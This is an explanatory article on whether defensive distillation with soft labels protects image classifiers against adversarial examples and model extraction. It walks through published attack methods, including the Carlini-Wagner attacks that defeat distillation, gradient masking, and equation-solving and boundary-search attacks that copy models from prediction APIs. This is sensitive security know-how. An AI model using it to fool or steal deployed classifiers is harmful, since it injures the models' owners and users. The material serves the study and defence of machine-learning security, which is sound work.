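# Does distillation from soft labels protect a model against both adversarial examples and model extraction?

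## What are soft labels, distillation and model extraction, and what is claimed about them?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against the unauthorised distillation of language models, traces the classical method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learns from the teacher's class probabilities. People usually use distillation to get a small student that can come close to the accuracy of a large teacher and costs much less to run.

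Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues applied distillation to another purpose, security, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016, first circulated in 2015). Their variant, defensive distillation, was meant to make a classifier harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. Some later authors claim that it also makes the student harder to copy for an outsider who can only send it queries. The two benefits would need different mechanisms and different evidence, and much of the confusion between them comes from the word "soft".

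### Logits, temperature and labels

A classifier is a model, here a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed number of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In distillation the softmax has one extra parameter, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_N / T)]

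Here z_i is the logit of class i and N is the number of classes. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T moves every probability towards 1/N, and lowering it towards 0 moves the top class's probability towards 1. An invented example with three classes of handwritten digit shows the effect.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.876 | 0.491 |
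| 1 | 4 | 0.118 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.180 |

The order of the classes is the same in both columns, so the predicted class does not depend on the temperature. The ratio of two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so a reader who knows T can calculate the gap between any two logits, even at a higher temperature. At T = 5, for example, five times the logarithm of 0.491/0.329 is 2, the gap between the logits 6 and 4. Only these gaps can be recovered, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*. Rounding the probabilities destroys this information, and at T = 1 it destroys the smallest probabilities first.

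A hard label names one class; as a vector, it has a 1 for that class and 0 everywhere else. A soft label is a vector of class probabilities used as a training target. With a hard label, the training loss has a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With a soft label q, the loss is −Σ q_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i, and every class contributes. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a digit to which the teacher assigns probability 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1. The student can learn from this soft label that the 7 looks rather like a 1, which the hard label leaves out.

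In ordinary distillation, the student is usually smaller than the teacher. Defensive distillation gives the student and teacher the same architecture, trains both at the same high temperature T, and resets T to 1 when the student is deployed.

### A wrong answer or a copy

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes an input X that the model classifies correctly and looks for a small change δ that makes the model misclassify X + δ. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues treat this as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest δ for which the model assigns X + δ to a class the attacker chose in advance. One of their illustrations is a handwritten cheque altered so that the machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. Other attackers only need the model to choose some wrong class.

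In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker tries to copy a model (the victim). The attacker sends it inputs, records its outputs, and trains a new model on the pairs. This can work even if the victim makes no mistakes. The victim's owner loses exclusive use of a model that was expensive to build.

An attack depends on what the attacker can see as well as on his goal. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the architecture and weights, from black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, and gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge. Knowing the weights helps greatly with evasion, because the attacker can compute gradients, the rates at which the outputs change with each input value, and use them to find the most effective alteration directly. Query-based extraction is a black-box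 attack almost by definition, since an attacker who already has the weights doesn't need a copy.

Depending on the service, a black-box attacker may see only a label, the top few probabilities, all the probabilities, or the logits. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, lists one more kind of output, explanations that highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the answer. It also describes two ways a black-box attacker can produce adversarial examples. The attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries, or train a copy, compute adversarial examples on the copy with white-box methods, and try them on the victim. Extraction can therefore help an attacker find adversarial examples, so a model that is easy to copy may be easier to fool.

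Two measures describe how good a copy is. For n test inputs x with correct labels y, where 1[…] counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

Accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[copy(x) = y]

Fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[copy(x) = victim(x)]

A copy's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the victim, including on the victim's errors. Copies with the same accuracy can differ widely in fidelity. Suppose the victim is right on 90 of 100 test images and the copy on 88. If the two models never err on the same image, fidelity is 78%. If the copy repeats all ten of the victim's errors and adds two of its own, fidelity is 98%. A thief who plans to sell a rival service cares mainly about accuracy, while fidelity is more useful to one who wants a stand-in for preparing adversarial examples.

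### Extraction as distillation by an outsider

An extractor feeds inputs to a trained model, collects the probability vectors and trains another model to reproduce them. This is distillation with the victim model as the teacher. Ullah and Khojasteh describe the attack this way, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) calls distillation a technique that attackers have turned into "a model extraction primitive". *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also treats extraction as a form of distillation, and separates authorised from adversarial distillation by permission and access. A company distilling its own model may use internal states and full probability distributions, while an outsider often has only the outputs.

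Oliynyk and colleagues state more exactly which forms of distillation an attacker can use to copy a model. The method must need only the teacher's responses, and it must start after the teacher has finished training. Defensive distillation meets both conditions.

The claim that distillation protects against model extraction is surprising, because distillation itself copies a network's behaviour into another network through its probability vectors. For the claim to hold, the same procedure must work badly when an attacker applies it to the student. This could be true, because the owner chose the temperature, held the original training inputs and could query the teacher without limit, and an attacker may have none of these advantages. The student, running at T = 1, may also return saturated outputs, which are vectors so close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest that they convey little more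 than a label. But if saturation protects the student, the protection comes from what the service returns, and the owner of an undistilled model can get it too by returning only labels.

### Three things called "soft"

"Soft" can describe a model's training targets, the outputs a service returns, or the shape of the function the model has learned. A model can be soft in any one of these ways without the others.

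Users of a service cannot directly see the soft labels used to train its model. The claim about this use of soft labels can be tested by comparing two models with the same architecture and training inputs, one trained on hard labels and the other on soft ones. The claim is that the model trained on soft labels needs larger alterations to its inputs before it makes a mistake, and that an extractor with the same number of queries and the same kind of answers gets a worse copy of it. The comparison cannot settle the second point if the models also differ in how much of their output they reveal.

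The owner of any model can choose to have it return soft probabilities. Dividing the logits by 5 before the softmax softens the probabilities but changes no decision, so the model still misclassifies every input it misclassified before. The claim about soft labels in this sense is that uncertain-looking outputs give an attacker less useful information. For extraction, the usual advice is the reverse. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) mentions omitting probability scores as an existing proposal against theft, and its own defence distorts the scores so that the extractor has to discard them and make significantly more queries. The *Input threats* guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends rounding or hiding confidence values against both evasion and model theft, but adds that attackers can still estimate confidence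 by probing with small variations of an input.

In defensive distillation, the student learns from soft labels but produces outputs that look like hard labels. Papernot and colleagues note that returning the temperature to T = 1 after training makes the probability vectors more discrete.

Ullah and Khojasteh use "soft labels" for the probabilities that a service returns, as do Oliynyk and colleagues. The usage is natural enough, because the copy is trained to match those probabilities. But the same term then refers to the owner's training targets in one paper and the thief's in another, which makes the difference easy to miss.

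In the sense that matters for adversarial examples, a soft function, more often called smooth, is one whose output changes slowly as its input changes. Papernot and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the size of the smallest alteration that changes its answer, averaged over natural inputs, and argue that distillation increases robustness by smoothing the model. A smooth function should, if anything, take fewer samples to copy, so it is difficult to see why smoothing would also make a model harder to extract. Khaled and colleagues found that adversarial training, a different way of making models robust, made them easier to extract, though their experiments did not cover distillation.

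Explanations of the defence often conflate softer output probabilities with smoother decision boundaries, which are the boundaries in input space where the predicted class changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023), for example, attributes the distilled model's resistance to both. Softer probabilities are not evidence of smoother boundaries, because changing the temperature when the model is in use does not move any boundary.

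### Where the two-part claim comes from

In their abstract and list of contributions, Papernot and colleagues, who invented defensive distillation, claim that it resists adversarial examples and improves generalisation beyond the training data, but not that it protects against extraction. Their threat model assumes that an attacker without the weights can query the network, approximately replicate it, and craft adversarial examples on the replica. Oliynyk and colleagues credit Papernot and a different group of co-authors with the first demonstration of this attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by two of the inventors, still aimed only to resist adversarial examples. It conceded that attackers could evade the original defence, as *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already claimed.

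Reference works mostly present distillation as a defence against adversarial examples, its original purpose. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it as a way to obtain smooth classifiers that resist such examples. MITRE, the American research organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists network distillation as a technique for robustness to adversarial inputs, and OWASP puts distillation among the controls specific to evasion. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces defences against extraction that range from perturbation and watermarking to anomaly detection and differential privacy, but does not include distillation in that list. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes ensembles of distilled models against extraction, which is different from claiming that soft labels protect a single student.

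A blog post by Neptune (2024), a machine-learning software company, counts model theft among "adversarial attacks" and lists defensive distillation among the defences that improve robustness. This loose terminology could easily lead a reader to conclude that distillation also works against theft, though the post's summary does not quite say so.

*SEDA* (Imam, Almakky and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a classifier that detects tuberculosis in chest x-rays, explicitly claims that distillation protects against both kinds of attack. It says that distillation with soft probabilities brings uncertainty into the outputs, "making it more difficult for adversarial and privacy attacks", and it counts model extraction among the privacy attacks. It cites the paper by Papernot and colleagues for the advice to use defensive distillation against extraction, but that paper's stated contributions don't include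 protection against extraction. *SEDA* also moves from soft training labels to soft answers, and concludes from there that an attacker is less likely to recover the model's exact parameters. However, the attacker in its own experiment trained a small network of a different design on the victim model's answers and did not try to recover the parameters.

Most sources that repeat the claim don't test it, but Imam and colleagues did. They report that a copy of their distilled model reached 81.86% accuracy, against 84.57% for a copy of the undistilled one. But only the distilled model had gone through adversarial training. They also tested an undistilled model with adversarial training, and its copy reached 81.43%. On the test set of 700 images, the copy of the distilled model therefore got three more images right, which means the distilled model was copied slightly better.

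## Why did defensive distillation seem to stop adversarial examples, and why did it fail?

The inventors of defensive distillation claimed only one security benefit for it, resistance to adversarial examples, and their experimental results looked very strong when they appeared in late 2015. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley had published two papers, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with attacks that succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images they tried. Both sets of experiments appear to be sound. Their results differ because of the size of the student's logits, which has little to do with soft labels.

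### The procedure

Papernot and colleagues start with an ordinary training set in which every input has a hard label. The model's owner then takes four steps.

1. Train the teacher on the hard labels, with a softmax that divides the logits by a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training input, still at temperature T, and record the probability vectors. These are the soft labels.
3. Train the student, a network with the same architecture, on the same inputs with the soft labels in place of the hard ones, again at temperature T.
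4. Deploy the student with the temperature set back to 1.

Defensive distillation requires one extra training run, and the deployed network is as fast as an undistilled one. The method applies only to models that end in a softmax or a similar function, because other models have no temperature to raise.

The student's training objective is odd for a defence, because a perfectly trained student would behave exactly like its teacher on the training inputs. The loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which measures how far the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that perfect training would have this result, but answer that real training uses a finite sample and an approximate optimiser, and that in practice they see the student do better than the teacher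 under attack.

### The argument from the Jacobian

Papernot and colleagues expect the student to be more robust for two reasons, one of which concerns the labels. A hard label pushes the network towards full confidence in a single class, even when an image has features of two, such as an 8 that contains the curves of a 3. A soft label constrains every output in proportion to its likelihood, which they expect to reduce overfitting. They also argue from learning theory that the student should generalise well, but concede that they have not strictly proved it.

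Their other reason concerns the Jacobian, the table of gradients with one entry for each pair of output probability and input value. In condensed form, Papernot and colleagues derive this entry for class i and input value X_j:

∂F_i/∂X_j = (1/T) · F_i · [∂z_i/∂X_j − Σ_l F_l · ∂z_l/∂X_j]

F_i is the probability of class i at temperature T, and z_i is its logit. If the logits stay fixed, raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both because of the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them. A network with a small Jacobian responds weakly to small input changes, so an attacker should need larger ones.

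The deployed student runs at T = 1, however, where the factor 1/T is gone. Papernot and colleagues address this only briefly. Resetting the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, so they suppose that training has encoded the lower sensitivity in the weights, where it survives the reset. They call this their intuition and write that "further formal analysis is needed". The derivation also depends heavily on the logits staying fixed, but training changes them.

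### The experiments of 2015 and 2016

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two standard sets of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 black-and-white handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They trained a nine-layer network for each. Without distillation, the networks reached 99.51% accuracy on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10, and distillation never lowered either accuracy by more than 1.37%.

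The attack, called the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It computes the Jacobian, ranks the input values by how strongly they push the network towards a chosen wrong class, changes the highest-ranked ones by a large fixed amount, and repeats. Papernot and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had changed more than 112 input values, reasoning that a person or an anomaly detector would notice anything larger. They tried to turn each of 100 test images from each collection into all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

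| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Soft labels alone don't explain the protection, which appeared only as the temperature rose. The student distilled at T = 1 learned from its teacher's full probability vectors, like every other student in the table, yet the attack still succeeded on 91% of MNIST attempts. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often against this student than against the undistilled network.

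Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on smoothed labels, which give 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to each of the others. The attack succeeded 86% of the time. They suggest that smoothed labels protect less because they carry no information about which classes resemble each other. But the network trained on soft labels at T = 1, which do carry that information, did no better. Both networks were trained at an ordinary temperature.

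Two further measurements seemed to confirm that distillation smoothed the model. Without distillation, the average size of the gradients an attacker would use was below 10^-40 for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At T = 100, it was below that level for 7,908. Robustness, the share of input values an attacker must change, rose on MNIST from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. However, Papernot and colleagues estimated robustness by counting the changes that JSMA made, so an attack that searches badly makes a network look robust. JSMA could change at most 112 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, or 14.3%. A score of 13.79% is so close to that limit that it may mostly reflect attempts that reached it without succeeding.

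Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, tested a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step that moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in the direction the gradient indicates will increase the loss. With ε = 0.3, it fooled the undistilled MNIST network on 88.03% of the test images but the student at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%. The defence had by then stopped two quite different attacks, one that changed a few pixels a lot and another that changed every pixel a little. However, both used the gradient of the network's output to choose how to change the pixels. The 2015 paper had warned that other attacks might succeed, and had named the optimisation method that researchers first used to find adversarial examples.

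### What a high training temperature does to the logits

Step 1 of the procedure trains the teacher on hard labels while the softmax divides its logits by T. The loss is low only when the correct class gets a probability near 1, which after the division requires logits about T times larger than usual. The network can produce logits that large, so training enlarges them until they cancel the division by T. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at the same T, so its logits end up the same size. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 on the undistilled network and 482 on the student trained at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

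Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits (5, 3, 0), and a network trained at temperature T = 20 has learned logits exactly 20 times larger. After training, the owner sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

| Network | Logits | Probabilities at T = 20 | Probabilities at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at T = 1 | (5, 3, 0) | (0.373, 0.337, 0.290) | (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) |
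| Trained at T = 20 | (100, 60, 0) | (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) | (1, 4 × 10^-18, 4 × 10^-44) |

The second network's output at T = 1 is so saturated that a user who received it to ten decimal places would see 1, 0 and 0.

The gradient disappears along with the small probabilities. The rate at which the top class's probability p changes with its own logit is p(1 − p) at T = 1, which is about 0.109 for the ordinary network and about 4 × 10^-18 for the enlarged one. The enlarged logits respond 20 times more strongly to each pixel, but that makes no practical difference to a number so small. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so p is stored as exactly 1 and the computed slope is exactly 0. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner report that this rounding to zero happens in most cases on distilled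 networks.

The same example shows the error in the Jacobian argument. If the logits are T times larger, their derivatives are too, which exactly cancels the factor 1/T. At its training temperature, such a student is just as sensitive as an ordinary network at T = 1. When the temperature returns to 1, the student's output becomes extremely flat at inputs it classifies confidently and T times steeper at a boundary where two classes tie, but the boundary does not move. Papernot and colleagues measured the flatness at test images and took it as a sign that the boundary was far away, but the gradient at a point does not determine the distance to the boundary.

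An owner could get the same effect without distillation by multiplying a trained network's logits by 20. JSMA would fail in the same way, but every adversarial example that worked before would still work. A real student's logits are not exact multiples of an ordinary network's, so distillation may also have a small effect on the decision boundary, which can only be measured with attacks that work despite large logits.

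Saturation was already visible in the first paper. Papernot and colleagues report that the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 students, counting every wrong answer as zero, rises from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, and they present the increase as a benefit. The student at T = 20 was right on 81.39% of the images, so its average confidence when it was right must have been about 99.6%.

Other measurements in the paper fit this account less well. To explain why the protection levels off at high temperatures, the paper reports that the CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averages 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the 0.1 of a uniform guess. A network that had enlarged its logits during training would still be confident at its training temperature. These numbers look more like those of a single ordinary network evaluated at three temperatures, though the paper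 does not say which network was measured.

### Why ordinary distillation does not enlarge the logits

The enlargement comes from training the teacher on hard labels at a high temperature. When people use distillation to get a smaller model, they normally start with a teacher trained at T = 1 and raise the temperature only to produce the soft labels and train the student.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper in which Hinton and colleagues introduced the method, shows what the student then learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to a student logit z_i is (1/T)(q_i − p_i), where q_i and p_i are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature T. If T is large compared with the logits, and each model's logits average to zero, this is approximately

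(z_i − v_i) / (N · T²)

where v_i is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Training pulls each student logit towards the corresponding teacher logit, so the student's logits end up the same size as the teacher's. In the table above, a teacher with logits (5, 3, 0) produces the soft label (0.373, 0.337, 0.290) at T = 20. A student that reproduces this label at T = 20 also has logits with gaps of 2 and 3, and when its owner deploys it at T = 1 it returns the ordinary probabilities (0.876, 0.118, 0.006).

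The table also shows that the soft labels in defensive distillation are much less soft than their name suggests. A teacher with enlarged logits gives (0.876, 0.118, 0.006) at T = 20, the same probabilities as an undistilled network at T = 1.

Descriptions of the original method differ. Papernot and colleagues write that Hinton's teacher, too, is trained at a high temperature, while Carlini and Wagner write that it is trained "in a standard manner". The result about matching logits holds in both cases, because the student's logits end up the same size as its teacher's. Knowing that a model was distilled from soft labels is therefore not enough to tell whether its outputs are saturated, since that depends on how its teacher was trained. This matters for extraction too, because the probabilities from a student of an ordinary teacher contain about as much information as those from an undistilled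 model.

### Attacks that allow for large logits

Carlini and Wagner's first attack was a small repair to JSMA. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* replaces the student's output, for the purpose of computing gradients, with

F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x) / T)

where Z(x) is the vector of logits. In the example, dividing by 20 turns (100, 60, 0) back into (5, 3, 0), and the slope returns from 4 × 10^-18 to 0.109. Temperature never affects the predicted class, so any image that fools F̂ also fools the deployed student. The attacker does need the logits, which he has if he knows the weights. Saturated probabilities alone, once rounded, would not let him recover them.

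Distillation defeats both versions of JSMA, for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they attacked their distilled networks with the version that uses the softmax output, which fails because its gradient vanishes. The version in the original JSMA paper uses the logits, whose gradient does not vanish, but it gives equal weight to all changes in the logits, including those that don't affect the answer. For example, if changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 but also raise another class's logit from −100 to −80, the attack may reject the pixel, even though the other class still has no chance of being chosen. Larger logits make this problem worse.

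Besides dividing by T, Carlini and Wagner simplified the score that ranks the pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. The modified attack made an MNIST student trained at T = 100 predict the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the unmodified attack. It changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so the distilled network looks slightly easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

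Their second paper replaced JSMA with three new attacks, one for each common measure of how much an image has changed. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The L2 attack looks for the alteration δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the logit of the target class t, or zero once t is ahead. The softmax does not appear in this expression, so saturation cannot affect it. Logits that are 100 times larger only make f 100 times larger, and the attack searches for a suitable value of the constant c in any case.

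Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the original networks for both image collections, distilled them at T = 100, and ran the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each. All three attacks made the networks output the chosen wrong class every time. This 100% success rate counts alterations of any size, whereas the earlier 0.45% was measured with a limit of 112 changes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The size of the alterations is more informative, and these are the averages for a randomly chosen target class.

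| Measure | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, the new attack needs to change 19 pixels of a distilled network's input, far below the old limit of 112. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used needs to change 45, even on an undefended network.

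Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ alterations had to be about 80% larger than without distillation. Even so, the larger alterations are very small. An L∞ change of 0.023 is about 6 steps on the usual 255-level brightness scale, compared with about 3 without distillation, and that increase is too small to protect a model in practice.

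They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with students trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell sharply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was only −0.05. Because the networks are the same and only the attack differs, this is the most direct evidence in either paper that raising the temperature made JSMA fail without moving adversarial examples farther away.

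Carlini and Wagner also tested an attack that doesn't use the student's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network trained on half the data, then tried them on a second network trained on the other half. Such examples transfer more often if the first network misclassifies them confidently, so the researchers required the target class's logit to exceed all others by a margin κ and raised κ step by step. Nearly all the examples transferred to an undistilled network once κ reached 20, while transferring all of them to a distilled student required κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. An attacker who can't see the student's weights can use this method with any similar network, including a copy extracted from the student.

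Saturation does not explain one result. Dividing the logits by T should also make the fast gradient sign method work again, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still stops that attack after the division, and write that they cannot explain why. Something about a distilled network besides its vanishing gradients must therefore affect single-step attacks. This is little help to a defender, because an attacker can use a better method. The fast gradient sign method gives up accuracy for speed, and even against the undistilled MNIST network it reached a randomly chosen target class on only 42% of attempts.

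### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation became a standard example of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term for a defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, and credit the definition to a 2017 paper by Papernot and others. They list five warning signs:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
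- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack fails on some inputs even when it may alter them without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
- Allowing larger alterations does not raise the success rate.

Their experiments did not include defensive distillation, but the defense clearly shows the second sign. Examples made on a different network fooled the student, while JSMA, with full access to the student's weights, almost always failed. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so if one does, the attack method is probably at fault.

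The mistake was common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Researchers then began to treat their five signs of masked gradients as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing the signs, so passing the test does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that their list might not cover every case.

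An attack can only put an upper limit on a model's robustness. If it finds an adversarial example at some distance from an input, the nearest one is at that distance or closer. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may be poor. Papernot and colleagues could not tell from their experiments which was the case. Carlini and Wagner sensibly advise designers who see an attack fail to find out why, and to ask whether a small change to the attack would make it work.

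### The 2017 variant

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel concede that adversarial examples transfer to distilled networks and that the defence destroyed the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They propose a replacement that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the enlarged logits.

The new method trains the first network in the ordinary way. It then runs that network 20 times on each training input with dropout switched on, so that a random selection of neurons is missing each time, and measures how much the logits vary between runs. A large variance σ(x) means that the network is uncertain about x. The second network has one more class than the first, an outlier class for suspicious inputs, and it learns from these labels:

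- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max
- outlier class: α · σ(x) / σ_max
- every other class: 0

The main experiments use α = 0.9, which gives the input with the highest variance 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for the outlier class. An extra term in the training loss deals with very small alterations.

These are still soft labels, but the new method keeps little of the original idea. The 2015 paper argued that soft labels help because they show which wrong classes an input resembles, whereas the new labels give every wrong class zero. The new method also drops the high temperature. Both methods use one network to label the training data for another.

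Papernot and McDaniel tested the variant on MNIST with the fast gradient method, JSMA and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner. Against an undefended network, these attacks succeeded 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. The defended network assigned a large share of the images altered by the first two attacks to the correct class or the outlier class, as long as the L2 distance stayed below about 4. The third attack could still succeed with κ between 2 and 2.5. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 98.41% to 97.28%.

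The results were similar when the attacks came from a separate network, whether or not that network had the same defence. "Extending Defensive Distillation" takes this as a sign that the variant masks gradients less. This is a better test than the original defence received in 2015, but the paper describes its evaluation as preliminary and covers only handwritten digits. It also reports no adaptive attack designed around the outlier class or the extra term in the loss, and the original defence held up well until somebody designed an attack for it.

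## How much more does an extractor learn from probabilities than from labels?

If saturated outputs make a defensively distilled student harder to copy, the protection can be no greater than what an extractor loses by working from labels instead of probabilities. For the simplest models, an extractor needs roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries with labels as with probabilities. For deep image classifiers, the loss is smaller and less consistent. In recent comparisons, copies trained on labels were 0 to 13 percentage points less accurate than copies trained on probabilities.

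### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a common classifier for two classes. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x is the sum of the products. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

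log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The extractor knows the left side and chose x, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as the inputs don't all lie on one hyperplane (a line, if there are two features). The extractor can pick all the inputs in advance and needs no training data.

Suppose the victim has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0.5, and labels an input A if p is above 0.5 and B otherwise. Three queries give the following answers.

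| Query (x₁, x₂) | p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | b = 0.50 | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | w₁ + b = 2.50 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w₂ + b = −0.50 | B |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The copy is now the same model as the victim and gives the same output on every input.

From the labels in the last column alone, the extractor would have three inequalities: b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b < 0. A model with weights 0 and −3 and b = 1 also satisfies them, even though it ignores the first feature. More labels would rule that model out, but no number of labels can distinguish the victim from a model with weights 20 and −10 and b = 5, which has the same boundary but logits ten times as large.

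An extractor who only wants the boundary can search for it. The victim labels (0, 0) as A and (0, 1) as B, so the boundary crosses the line between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval, so ten queries locate the crossing to within 0.001. Two crossings determine the boundary. An older attack by Lowd and Meek searches this way, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to measure how many more queries extraction takes with labels alone. Extracting their two-class models took 41 queries on average with probabilities, and the copies matched the victims on every input tested. With labels, the Lowd-Meek attack took about 2,050 queries.

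They also tried a label-only method that needs fewer queries. It trains a copy, sends the victim new inputs that the copy is least certain about, and retrains. The averages below use this method for the first two kinds of victim and random queries for the neural networks, where choosing the inputs hardly helped. Agreement means fidelity on test data, though Tramèr and colleagues do not always say which inputs the "over" figures refer to.

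| Victim | With probabilities | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% agreement | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.16% |

(The paper prints the last figure as an error rate, evidently by mistake.) The probabilities don't have to be very precise. Rounding them to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on the models with several classes, and even at two decimals it did far better than the attack with labels. But if the output saturates and the service returns p as exactly 1, the logarithm is infinite and the extractor gets no equation.

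Probabilities can also help where there is no equation to solve, as with decision trees. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, with a label and a confidence score. Many leaves have a unique score, which identifies them. The extractor changes one feature at a time and notes when the score changes, which reveals the thresholds where the tree branches. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, Tramèr and colleagues trained a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves, then attacked it from a second account and recovered it exactly with 1,150 queries.

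### Training a copy on the answers

The largest neural network in those experiments had 2,225 parameters. A modern image classifier has millions, and its equations are nonlinear, so an extractor trains a copy on the victim's outputs instead of solving for the weights. The extractor uses the soft-label loss if the victim returns probabilities and the hard-label loss if it returns only a label.

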